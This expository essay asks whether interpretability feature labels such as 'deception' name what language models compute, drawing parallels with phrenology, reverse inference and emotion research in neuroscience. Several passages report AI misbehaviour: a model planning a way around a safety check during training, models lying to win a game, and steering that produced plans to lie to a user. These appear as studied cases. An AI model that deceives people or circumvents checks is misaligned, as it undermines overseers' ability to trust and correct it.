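# Do labels for features in language models name what the model computes? The cognitive ontology problem in interpretability

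## What does a feature label claim?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. Researchers often break the internal activity of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, into thousands or millions of components called features. They give each feature a short description, called its label. Some labels name topics, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Others use everyday words about the mind, such as "deception" or "guilt". Neuroscientists and philosophers have long argued over whether words like "memory" and "fear" match anything in the brain. They call this the cognitive ontology problem. A cognitive ontology is a list of the kinds of mental states and processes that a science assumes to exist. A similar doubt applies to feature labels, and it matters in practice because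 AI companies now use labelled features to look for misconduct by their own models.

Feature 14971 in Gemma Scope, a public collection of features for Google's Gemma models, has the label "deception and betrayal". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for this feature in transcripts of a game in which language models lied to win, and found it inactive in most of them. This result shows that the label is wrong if it means that the feature is active when the model deceives. But the label could still be right if it means only that the feature responds to text about deception, since liars seldom mention that they are lying.

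### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and many more in commercial models. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

A single neuron, which corresponds to one entry in the list, usually has no single clear meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons.

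Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial properties, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The pentagon's directions overlap, so an active property also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, but neighbours are so rarely present together that this causes little error. Large networks have far more room for such overlap, because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues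 said they did not know how much of the toy result carries over to real models.

If superposition is right, the units worth naming are directions. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct each of the first one's activations by combining a few directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply it to language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

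An SAE works in two steps. Its encoder takes the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The list of strengths is the sparse code, so called because nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each weighted by its strength, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}$:

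$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total feature strength, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty just by making strengths tiny and directions long. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary.

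The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

The loss rewards compact reconstruction and doesn't refer to words, concepts or minds. Researchers hope that the compact pieces will also be meaningful, and often they are. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activations, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words like "let's". A person or, usually, another language model assigns a meaning to a feature only after training, by reading the passages on which it fires and writing a label.

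This literature also uses three other tools. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. A concept vector is a direction they compute from examples of a concept named in advance. For fear, they might subtract the average activations on neutral stories from the average activations on stories about fear. Steering means adding a direction to the activations or removing it from them while the model runs, to see how the output changes.

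### Four things a label can mean

A researcher who writes "deception" beside a feature could be claiming any of the following:

1. The feature fires on text about deception.
2. The feature represents the concept of deception.
3. The model uses the feature in the way the concept implies, so that, say, strengthening it produces deceit.
4. The model is itself deceiving someone when the feature is active.

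Evidence that a feature is linked to certain text is the easiest to get. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade how well passages matched the proposed descriptions of a few selected features, using roughly a thousand activations of each. For features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, nearly all of the strongest activations matched. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, that a description that predicts when a feature fires distinguishes one sort of context from another but does not establish the feature's causal role.

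Saying that a feature represents a concept means more than saying that the two occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something and so to guide behaviour. It distinguishes the vehicle, here a direction in activation space, from its content, the thing it stands for. Researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to find a vehicle and assume its content. Philosophers disagree about what determines content, but most theories draw on what usually activates the component, what it does downstream, or both. A feature that fires on stories of betrayal might represent *deception*, *broken promises* or just *spy fiction*, and researchers cannot tell which from passages that contain all three.

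Steering gives evidence about how a model uses a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet study that appeared two years later, includes an experiment on a feature for secrecy. When the researchers held the feature at five times its highest observed strength, the model's private notes included a plan to lie to the user. This is a causal effect, but at a strength the feature never reaches by itself. The paper makes a similar reservation about its features for hate speech, noting that forcing the model into a racist tirade does not mean it would produce one in normal operation.

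A feature's effect on behavior can also be the opposite of what its label suggests. In the system card (the safety report issued with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) examined features that are active when the model oversteps its permissions. Strengthening them made the misconduct more likely in some contexts, but in others it made the model more cautious, apparently by making the transgression more salient. A label such as "rule violation" fits both effects, but a reader who took it to mean an urge to break rules would be wrong about the contexts where the model became more cautious.

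The remaining claim, that the model is deceiving someone, matters most for safety and is the one that labels most readily suggest. Templeton and colleagues warned against it in their introduction, where they distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying.

The difference can change how we should interpret an experiment. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to attend to its own processing and then asked whether it was conscious. They steered features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty". Turning these features down made the model answer yes almost every time, and turning them up made it do so much less often. This result suggests that the model's claims of experience are not mere role-play if the features govern its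 honesty about itself, but not if they govern something else, such as a readiness to play along with a story. As a check, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. But one of their features was labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and when DeLeeuw and colleagues pushed a feature with the same label to both extremes in the same model, the model kept lying about its role in their game.

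The four claims do not form a strict hierarchy, because a model could do something without having the concept of it. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using a feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled as sycophantic praise. People can be sycophantic without thinking of sycophancy, or even having the concept. Sycophancy is a disposition or a character trait, and a feature that tracked it would be different in kind from one that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. By the same reasoning, a model might deceive while every feature for the *concept* of deception stayed inactive.

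### Concepts and attitudes

Chalmers also explains why the step to "the model is deceiving" is so large. He distinguishes concepts, such as *human* or *bridge*, from propositions, which combine concepts into something true or false, and from attitudes, such as believing a proposition or wanting it to be true. Each distinction matters for prediction. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on doing so. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

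Chalmers proposes that the field aim for thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgement at 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. An SAE connected to a model logs only active features, some of which are concepts. At the same moment it might list *chess*, *queen* and *winning*, and it would list the same features if the program feared that its opponent was about to win. Chalmers allows that some features may stand for whole propositions or for attitudes such as uncertainty. But there can't be a separate feature for every proposition, so a thought log would also need some way to read how concepts combine. He also finds no published evidence that SAEs capture goals.

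An active *deception* feature could reflect a plan to mislead the user, a suspicion that the user is lying, a resolution to be honest, or a scene in a novel. Anthropic encountered this ambiguity when it used labelled features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Its pipeline had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

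What survives such filtering can be informative. In one case, a safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the check. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote, though the text mentioned neither, so they were tracking more than its wording. Anthropic interpreted them as evidence that the model was circumventing the check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

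One could object that language models have no beliefs or intentions, so the last claim is always false. On the standard philosophical account, as Williams and colleagues set it out, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to assert what one does not believe. Whether any current model meets these conditions is controversial. Chalmers responds by using thinner notions that do not require a mind, in the sense in which even a thermostat has a goal. Deception could also be defined by its effects on users. That works for testing behaviour, but it gives up the assumption that some internal state distinguishes deception, and the hope of detecting deception from a model's features depends on that assumption.

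### One part or several

Even if some internal state sets one lie apart, other deceptions may involve different states. The cognitive ontology question here is whether "deception" picks out one of the model's own working parts or is a human grouping of several parts that have little in common besides the word. If deception is what philosophers call a real kind, one whose members share causes or effects, then what a researcher learns from one case will hold for others. Otherwise, a detector built on one case may miss the rest.

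Williams and colleagues describe three hypothetical mechanisms that a search for deception might find. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third holds back a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal information the model has. Williams and colleagues raise an ethical concern, since only the mechanism that fools regulators clearly should be removed. The example is also relevant to labels, because the three mechanisms need not share any computation.

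There is a little evidence from real models. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input. Its ten main deception features formed a connected network, in which "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" were especially central. Strengthening or suppressing those two together changed the model's behaviour significantly more than doing the same to control pairs. The paper concludes that deception is identifiable as a cluster of features. That may be right, and the features are more unified than a sceptic would expect. But neither central feature is specific to deceit. A doctor keeping a patient's confidence is also obscuring information, and the model might use the same network whenever it withholds something, whether or not it is lying.

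## How well do mental categories map onto the brain?

For two centuries, neuroscientists have tried to find the parts of the brain that match everyday mental categories such as "memory", "language" and "fear". They have had some clear successes, though mostly with functions much simpler than these.

### Gall's faculties

Faculty psychology, a common theory in the eighteenth century, explained what people do by a set of mental powers, or faculties, such as memory, judgement and will. The German physician Franz Josef Gall (1758–1828) drew up a longer list of 27 narrower faculties, including verbal memory, parental love and secretiveness, and assigned each one its own organ in the brain. His doctrine, known as phrenology, also held that a strong faculty has a large organ, and that a large organ makes a bump in the skull.

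According to W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, a textbook history, the idea went back to Gall's schooldays, when he noticed that classmates who were good at memorizing had bulging eyes. He later placed verbal memory in the brain just behind the eyes. He located acquisitiveness by measuring the heads of boys who ran errands for him. The committed thieves had bumps above and in front of the ears, where the honest boys' heads were flat.

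Two of Gall's mistakes are easy to see now. The shape of the skull does not follow the shape of the brain beneath it, and he explained away every counterexample. If a generous man had a large organ of acquisitiveness, Gall could say that a large organ of benevolence counteracted it. His list of faculties was also a problem that better measurements would not have fixed. He treated qualities such as acquisitiveness as elementary, when they probably result from many interacting factors.

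The French scientist Pierre Flourens (1794–1867) removed parts of animals' brains and watched what changed. Gall had assigned sexual desire to the cerebellum, at the base of the brain, but a dog whose cerebellum Flourens had removed kept its senses and intelligence and could not coordinate its movements. When Flourens cut away the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from birds in deeper and deeper slices, they gradually lost all their senses together, along with the capacity for voluntary action. He concluded that these functions were spread evenly over the cortex. Gall objected that such cuts damaged every organ at once, and he was at least partly right, according to W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*. Most scientists still sided with Flourens. By 1843, according to *Phrenology in the science and culture of the 19th century*, they had rejected phrenology and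 every other form of cerebral localization.

The case of Louis Victor Leborgne helped revive the idea in 1861. He had lost his speech 21 years earlier and could say only "tan", but he understood what people said to him and answered numerical questions by holding up fingers. After he died, the surgeon Paul Broca found an egg-sized area of damage in Leborgne's left frontal lobe. Broca then collected more cases of lost speech, and the damage almost always included the same region, which now bears his name. According to W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived*, the centre of Leborgne's damage lay very close to Gall's organ of verbal memory. So Gall had the place nearly right, but his name for it was misleading. He had based "verbal memory" on schoolboys who were good at memorising, whereas Leborgne had trouble producing words.

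### Why a wrong list still finds matches

Gall had only skulls to measure, but he might have kept his theory even with a brain scanner. In *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack imagined that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, had existed in the nineteenth century. Researchers would have scanned people using each of the mental faculties popular at the time. They would almost certainly have found regions reliably active for each one, and Gall could have read the scans as confirming his theory.

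In such studies, researchers scan people doing two tasks that supposedly differ in a single mental process, subtract one set of measurements from the other, and attribute the difference to that process. Suppose a phrenologist used this method to look for acquisitiveness, showing people some objects they wanted to own and others they did not care about. The desirable objects would hold their attention better, bring back memories and raise hopes of reward, so regions that support any of these processes would be more active. The result would hold up in new volunteers and might even be stronger in greedier people. This would not show that acquisitiveness is a single faculty, because the same result would appear if the word named a mixture of processes.

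Modern categories are better than Gall's, but researchers can still take them for granted in this way. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, found more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract contained the phrase "working memory task". The phrase implies that the task isolates working memory, the short-term store that people use to keep a phone number in mind. But making such a task harder can also change how people direct their attention and can upset those who start to fail. Either effect could produce brain activity that researchers then attribute to working memory.

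Experiments of this kind also don't test how a region behaves when people are doing something else, which matters when someone tries to infer a mental process from a brain scan.

### Reverse inference

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack used the term "reverse inference" for concluding that a mental process is occurring because a brain area associated with it is active. One of his examples is a study in which the striatum, a region that responds to reward, was more active in mother rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

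The press also infers mental states from brain activity. In *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a 2007 account of voters' brain scans. Pictures of the politician Fred Thompson had increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which the account called "a brain structure associated with empathy". The same region includes Broca's area, which is involved in language, so someone else could have concluded that Thompson made voters think about language.

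Reverse inference is not logically valid. Even if fear always activates a region, activity there does not imply fear, since other things may activate it too. But the activity can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let $M$ be the mental process and $A$ be activity in the region:

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

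The prior, $P(M)$, is the probability of the process given the task, before anyone looks at the scan, and $P(M \mid A)$ is the probability once the scan shows that the region is active. The difference between them depends on how much more often the region is active with the process than without it.

Poldrack estimated this for Broca's area and language using BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a 20 mm wide cube around a point in the area.

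| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. If language is as likely as not beforehand, so that the prior is 0.5, then:

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

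The odds rise from even to about 2.3 to 1. This factor of 2.3, called the Bayes factor, is weak evidence by a common convention that puts moderate evidence at 3 and strong evidence at 10. The prior will often be lower than 0.5, because people mostly use reverse inference for processes the task did not directly target. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity would raise the probability of language only to about 0.2.

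Smaller regions were more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Some of the weakness may therefore come from grouping neighbouring tissue that does different things.

A deeper problem is that these figures depend on how the comparisons are sorted into "language" and "not language", and BrainMap's categories were much coarser than those of current psychology. Poldrack concluded that powerful reverse inference would not be possible until there was a detailed cognitive ontology. Using Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly activity points to a category does not test whether the category is a good one.

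Poldrack and Yarkoni see the remaining difficulty as practical. No single study can include enough tasks to show that a region responds to only one process, but pooling thousands of studies helps. Narrower claims can also be safe. For example, if researchers already know that someone is reading, a certain pattern of activity may be good evidence that the person is decoding letters.

Anyone who takes an active "deception" feature as a sign that a language model is deceiving makes a reverse inference too. To judge the inference, they would need to know how often the feature is active when the model deceives, how often it is active when the model does not, and how common deception is.

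### Fear and the amygdala

The long dispute over emotion shows how hard it is to settle whether a category is a good one. On one view, which critics call locationist, each basic emotion has its own brain region or circuit: fear in the amygdala (a small structure deep in each temporal lobe), disgust in the insula, anger in the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness in the anterior cingulate cortex.

Fear seemed to map onto the amygdala especially well. When a rat freezes at a tone that it has learned to associate with a shock, the amygdala helps produce the changes in its heart and circulation. Electrically stimulating the amygdala can make rats retreat. A woman with damage to both amygdalae reported no fear when researchers brought her close to snakes and spiders. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes two early reviews of brain-scan research, covering 55 and 106 studies, that both connected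 fear with the amygdala.

In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager and colleagues applied a stricter test. They pooled brain-imaging studies that compared anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness with a neutral condition. They reasoned that if fear were located in the amygdala, the amygdala should be active whenever people are afraid (consistency) and inactive when they feel some other emotion (specificity).

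The amygdala's activity was neither consistent across studies of fear nor specific to fear. In studies of fear perception, where people look at frightened faces, for example, the amygdala stood out relative to the rest of the brain. But a direct count showed that it was about as likely to be active when people perceived other emotions. In studies where people felt emotions themselves, it was consistently active for disgust but not for fear. Every brain region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other.

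In these data, any special connection between fear and the amygdala was limited to perceiving fear, such as seeing it in a face. This differs from being afraid, much as reading about deception differs from deceiving.

Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the amygdala responds to whatever is salient, meaning new, uncertain or important to the organism. Frightening things are usually salient, which would explain why the amygdala looked like a fear centre. Unusual pictures also activate it. Its activity goes down when people prepare to speak to an audience, which is frightening but offers nothing striking to look at.

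### Constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of Lindquist's co-authors, has a theory of constructed emotion that would explain why researchers keep failing to find a fear region. It holds that the brain has no dedicated mechanism for fear, only general-purpose operations that combine in different ways. One operation senses the body and generates core affect, a feeling of pleasure or displeasure with some degree of arousal. Another, conceptualization, uses past experience to interpret that feeling in its situation, so the same racing heart can be experienced as fear, anger or just a physical symptom. Attention helps select what goes into this interpretation. The word "fear" then unites instances that may have little else in common.

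Barrett's theory predicts that regions involved in memory, language and attention will be active across many emotions, and Lindquist and colleagues found that they were. But the data support her theory less strongly than they count against the locationists, because her theory is compatible with almost any region being active in almost any emotion. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that its requirements are more flexible. People in a scanner also have to look at pictures and rate their feelings, which takes attention and language whichever theory of emotion is right. Lindquist and colleagues reply that subtracting the neutral condition should cancel this out, but it may not do so fully, since an upsetting picture may hold attention better than a dull one.

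### The case for basic emotions

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied animals, looked for emotions well below the cortex. He proposed separate inherited circuits for rage, fear, lust and several other emotions. *Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* describes evidence that animals still express emotions after even the most severe damage to the cortex, and that electrically stimulating deep structures produces different emotional behaviour depending on the site. Scans of people lying still cannot provide this kind of causal evidence. Some of these structures are also too small for scanners to resolve properly, including the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that Panksepp considered central. Lindquist and colleagues agree that it is practically impossible to test with imaging whether this region is specific to any emotion.

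Barrett and her co-authors accept that such circuits exist but object to naming them after emotions. A threatened rat may freeze, run away or kick bedding at the threat, and a different network controls each action. Calling all of them fear networks would make "fear" cover several mechanisms, while using the name for only one would leave out much of what people call fear. Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats did much to connect the amygdala with fear, came to a related conclusion. He now writes of "survival circuits" and reserves "fear" for the conscious feeling.

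The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs treats an emotion as a functional state, distinct from both the conscious feeling and the concept of the emotion. On this view, fear is whatever state connects many kinds of threat with many kinds of response. It should cause freezing in one situation and flight in another, so Adolphs does not see the variety of behaviour as an objection. The state also need not occupy a single brain region. This fits the case of the woman without a working amygdala, who had a panic attack after breathing carbon dioxide in a later experiment. Her brain could still produce something very like fear.

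*Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* points out that fear and anger can both be unpleasant and intense but still differ in kind. Animals have particular needs, and it would be odd if evolution had provided no distinct emotions for meeting them. This is a good objection to theories that describe emotions only by how pleasant and intense they are. Barrett's is not one of them, because in her theory conceptualization can turn the same core affect into different emotions.

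*Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, a textbook chapter, contrasts Lindquist's results with a 2010 meta-analysis by Katherine Vytal and Stephan Hamann, which compared activity across the whole brain and found reliable differences between basic emotions. Amygdala activity, for example, distinguished fear from happiness. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a region can be more active in fear than in happiness and still be active in both. It can therefore help to tell them apart without being specific to either.

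*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) extended this approach with a statistical model of brain activity in 148 studies. The model identified the right emotion out of five from a study's pattern of activity 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. So the everyday emotion categories correspond to something in brain data.

It is less clear what these patterns reflect. They run through networks that also serve attention, memory and perception, much as Barrett's theory would predict. A pattern that characterizes fear on average may also be absent in some cases of fear. And the classifier could be detecting differences in how researchers study each emotion. Lindquist and colleagues noticed that studies of fear perception and of disgust experience tended to use novel or unfamiliar pictures. If researchers mostly study fear with pictures and sadness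 with memories, a classifier could distinguish the two emotions by detecting whether people were looking at something or remembering it.

This evidence weighs heavily against the idea that each emotion has its own brain region. But fear could still be a real kind at another level, such as a deep circuit or a functional state, and researchers have not settled the question. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2025) still describes the locationists and the constructionists as the two predominant schools.

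### One region, many tasks

The same is true of other mental categories. Michael Anderson and colleagues analysed 1,469 imaging experiments and found that most brain regions, even fairly small ones, were active in several kinds of task. In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) attributes this to the way circuits acquire new uses as brains evolve and develop, often without losing their original ones. The anterior insula, the supposed seat of disgust, is one of the more versatile regions, according to *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions*.

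The hippocampus, another example, is best known for its role in memory, but De Brigard and Gessell, in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, list many other functions that researchers have connected with it, including navigation, imagining scenes and thinking about the future. Each of these activities also involves many other regions. De Brigard and Gessell conclude that matching each mental function to a single region, and each region to a single function, looks increasingly unrealistic.

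A brain region involved in many tasks may still have a single function. The hippocampus might perform one operation, such as binding separate elements into a scene, that remembering, navigating and imagining all require. In that case, the region would be specialized, but psychology would lack the right term for what it does. The overlap between tasks may also be smaller than it appears, because each fMRI measurement averages over many neurons. Two neighbouring groups of neurons with different functions can look like one group with both.

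Reuse explains how Broca could be right about his patients even though Poldrack found so little selectivity in the same area. Speech depends on Broca's area, so damage there can take away speech, but other tasks use the area too, which makes activity there only weak evidence of language.

### Where localization succeeded

Neuroscientists have had their clearest successes with simple functions. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied mild electric currents to a dog's cortex. Stimulating one point on the right side always bent the left forepaw, and stimulating a point nearby extended the left hind leg. David Ferrier then found that stimulating an area at the back of a monkey's brain made its eyes move as if it were looking at something. When he removed the area, the monkey went blind but kept its other senses. Both results linked the area to vision, and the effect was specific. No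 one has shown as much for the amygdala and fear. Brain scans have since revealed regions that respond preferentially to certain things people see, such as faces. "Face" is an everyday category, like "fear", so ordinary words do sometimes match what a brain region responds to.

Researchers could map complex abilities onto the brain once they divided them into simpler parts. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but understood little and mispronounced many words. They had damage in the left temporal lobe, near the area for hearing. Wernicke proposed that this region stores the sounds of words, that Broca's area stores the movements for saying them, and that fibres between the two let people monitor and correct their own speech. If so, damage to the fibres alone should cause mispronunciations but leave fluency and comprehension intact. No one had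 described such a disorder, but neurologists looked for it and soon found several cases. These patients also had great difficulty repeating what they heard, as expected if the connection between hearing and speaking words was broken. Wernicke could predict the disorder only because his theory divided language into several parts instead of treating it as one.

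## What should be done with mental categories that do not fit?

Dividing a category into simpler parts, as Wernicke did with language, does not always work. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about what to do with the categories that still do not fit. Some want to redefine or replace them, while others would keep them, either because they explain behaviour well or because everyday words about the mind were never meant to describe the brain.

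### The case of episodic memory

Episodic memory is the ability to remember particular events from one's own life. In the 1970s the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished it from semantic memory, which is general knowledge of the world. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?* (Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll, 2024), he later proposed that episodic memory depends on a dedicated brain system with its own store of information about events the person had experienced and only a limited ability to generate anything new.

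Tulving's later work raised doubts about this. In 1985 he reported on K.C., a patient with brain damage from a traffic accident. K.C. kept much of his general knowledge, but he could not recollect any event from his life or imagine events in his future. Brain scans later showed that remembering and imagining activate much of the same network, and many researchers now believe that a single system constructs scenes of possible events, past or future. On the strongest version of this view, the system works the same way for both, and no part of it serves memory alone.

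If that is right, Tulving's system does not exist, but it doesn't follow that nobody remembers anything. Andonovski and colleagues suggest that remembering might then be more like cherishing or overlooking something than like seeing. People cherish and overlook things whether or not the brain has a special system for it. So showing that a category does not map to one part of the brain is not enough to show that it names nothing real.

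### Refining the categories

In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed revising the list of mental functions until each one matched a brain structure, so that researchers could predict either from the other. Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, discusses their main example, an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe. It is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, so one group of researchers had concluded that its function was to identify written words. But it is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, and when they read braille. Price and Friston suggested a more general function, "sensorimotor integration", to cover all these tasks.

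A brain region that appears to have several functions could be doing the same thing every time, at a more abstract level. Klein compares this to the routine many computers have for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. An image program uses the routine to find fine detail that it can discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels, but the routine does the same thing in both. Tulving similarly redefined episodic memory more abstractly, as a system for "mental time travel", which covers imagining the future as well as remembering the past.

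Klein objects that a description general enough to cover every case may explain none of them. Nearly all of the cortex integrates sensory and motor information at some level of abstraction, so "sensorimotor integration" cannot explain why reading activates this area and not another. He compares the area to a piston in a diesel truck. The piston normally helps to drive the wheels, but when the driver uses the engine brake, it compresses air to slow the truck down. A description that covers both uses, such as "speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady", would apply equally to every other part of the engine. "Mental time travel" is much more specific, though it still leaves out what makes one imagined scene a memory and another a plan.

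Klein would instead describe what a region does in a given context, meaning the network of other regions it is working with. Researchers could then infer a specific function from the region's activity if they were sure the context was the same, which can be hard to establish. One group found that one area responded more to faces than to houses and took this as evidence for a specialized face module. Another group made the same comparison and concluded that a single process recognized both. The groups disagreed about whether looking at faces and looking at houses were two tasks or one.

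Large databases offer a more systematic way to refine the categories. Poldrack's Cognitive Atlas is an online catalogue of mental processes that researchers can compare with the results of many experiments. In 2010, Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues similarly tested the vocabulary of "cognitive control". They trained a classifier on brain-scan results to distinguish the patterns of activity for response selection, response inhibition, task switching, working memory and cognitive control itself. If the classifier could not distinguish two categories, that was a reason to merge them or drop one.

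Klein concludes that task switching, which did poorly, may not belong in a good cognitive ontology. He reports that most of the other patterns were fairly distinct. But Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, reports that working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control were hard to tell apart and might be a single function. So even with the data, it was not obvious how to revise the list. The patterns also overlapped, so researchers could not assign any category its own region.

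### Deriving new categories from data

Lenartowicz and colleagues could only merge or remove categories they had started with. Burnston, in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, sees this as a general weakness of databases that sort studies by mental category. These databases file a study under "memory" because its researchers thought they were studying memory. If that category turns out not to match any distinct pattern of activity, the database provides no better one.

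Anderson takes a more radical approach, building on his work on neural reuse. He describes each brain region by how strongly it responds across many kinds of task and calls this profile the region's "personality". For example, one region in the left parietal lobe responds most to tasks that require people to inhibit an action, and somewhat less to vision and motor learning. Researchers can then use statistical methods to look for a smaller number of underlying dimensions that account for the profiles. The approach does not assume that each region has one function, and a region's profile is meant to predict how active it will be in a wide range of tasks. But the dimensions may have no meaning in ordinary terms. The profiles also depend on existing names for kinds of task, such as "vision" and "inhibition", so Burnston's objection still partly applies.

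Researchers can also derive categories from behaviour. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, studied self-regulation, the ability to act in line with long-term goals. Psychologists measure it both with laboratory tasks, such as stopping a movement on a signal, and with surveys about people's habits and character. Eisenberg and colleagues compared individuals' results on a broad range of both and found little relationship between the two sets of measures. If tasks and surveys measured the same trait, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the other.

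The weak correlation between the tasks and the surveys is good evidence that psychologists have been using one term for at least two things. Noisy measurements can also produce a weak correlation, but Eisenberg and colleagues found reliable individual traits within the tasks and within the surveys, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This evidence did not require brain scans, which the project added later. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* describes scans of 103 people performing nine of the tasks.

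De Brigard and Gessell discuss a proposal by Sarah Genon and colleagues to search thousands of studies for everything a brain region is involved in, and then look for a single computation that underlies all of it. A project on episodic memory might apply this data-driven method to the hippocampus, and the computation it found might be nothing like memory.

However, brain data alone do not settle how finely to divide mental categories. *How to build a cognitive ontology* gives two reasons, taken from the philosophers Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver. First, two mechanisms can look different in detail but the same in outline, and no level of detail is uniquely correct. Second, researchers have to decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins. Remembering and imagining might count as one mechanism if both involve constructing a scene, and as two if only remembering has to draw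 on a record of a particular event. To choose between these descriptions, researchers need some prior idea of which capacity they want to explain.

### Real kinds

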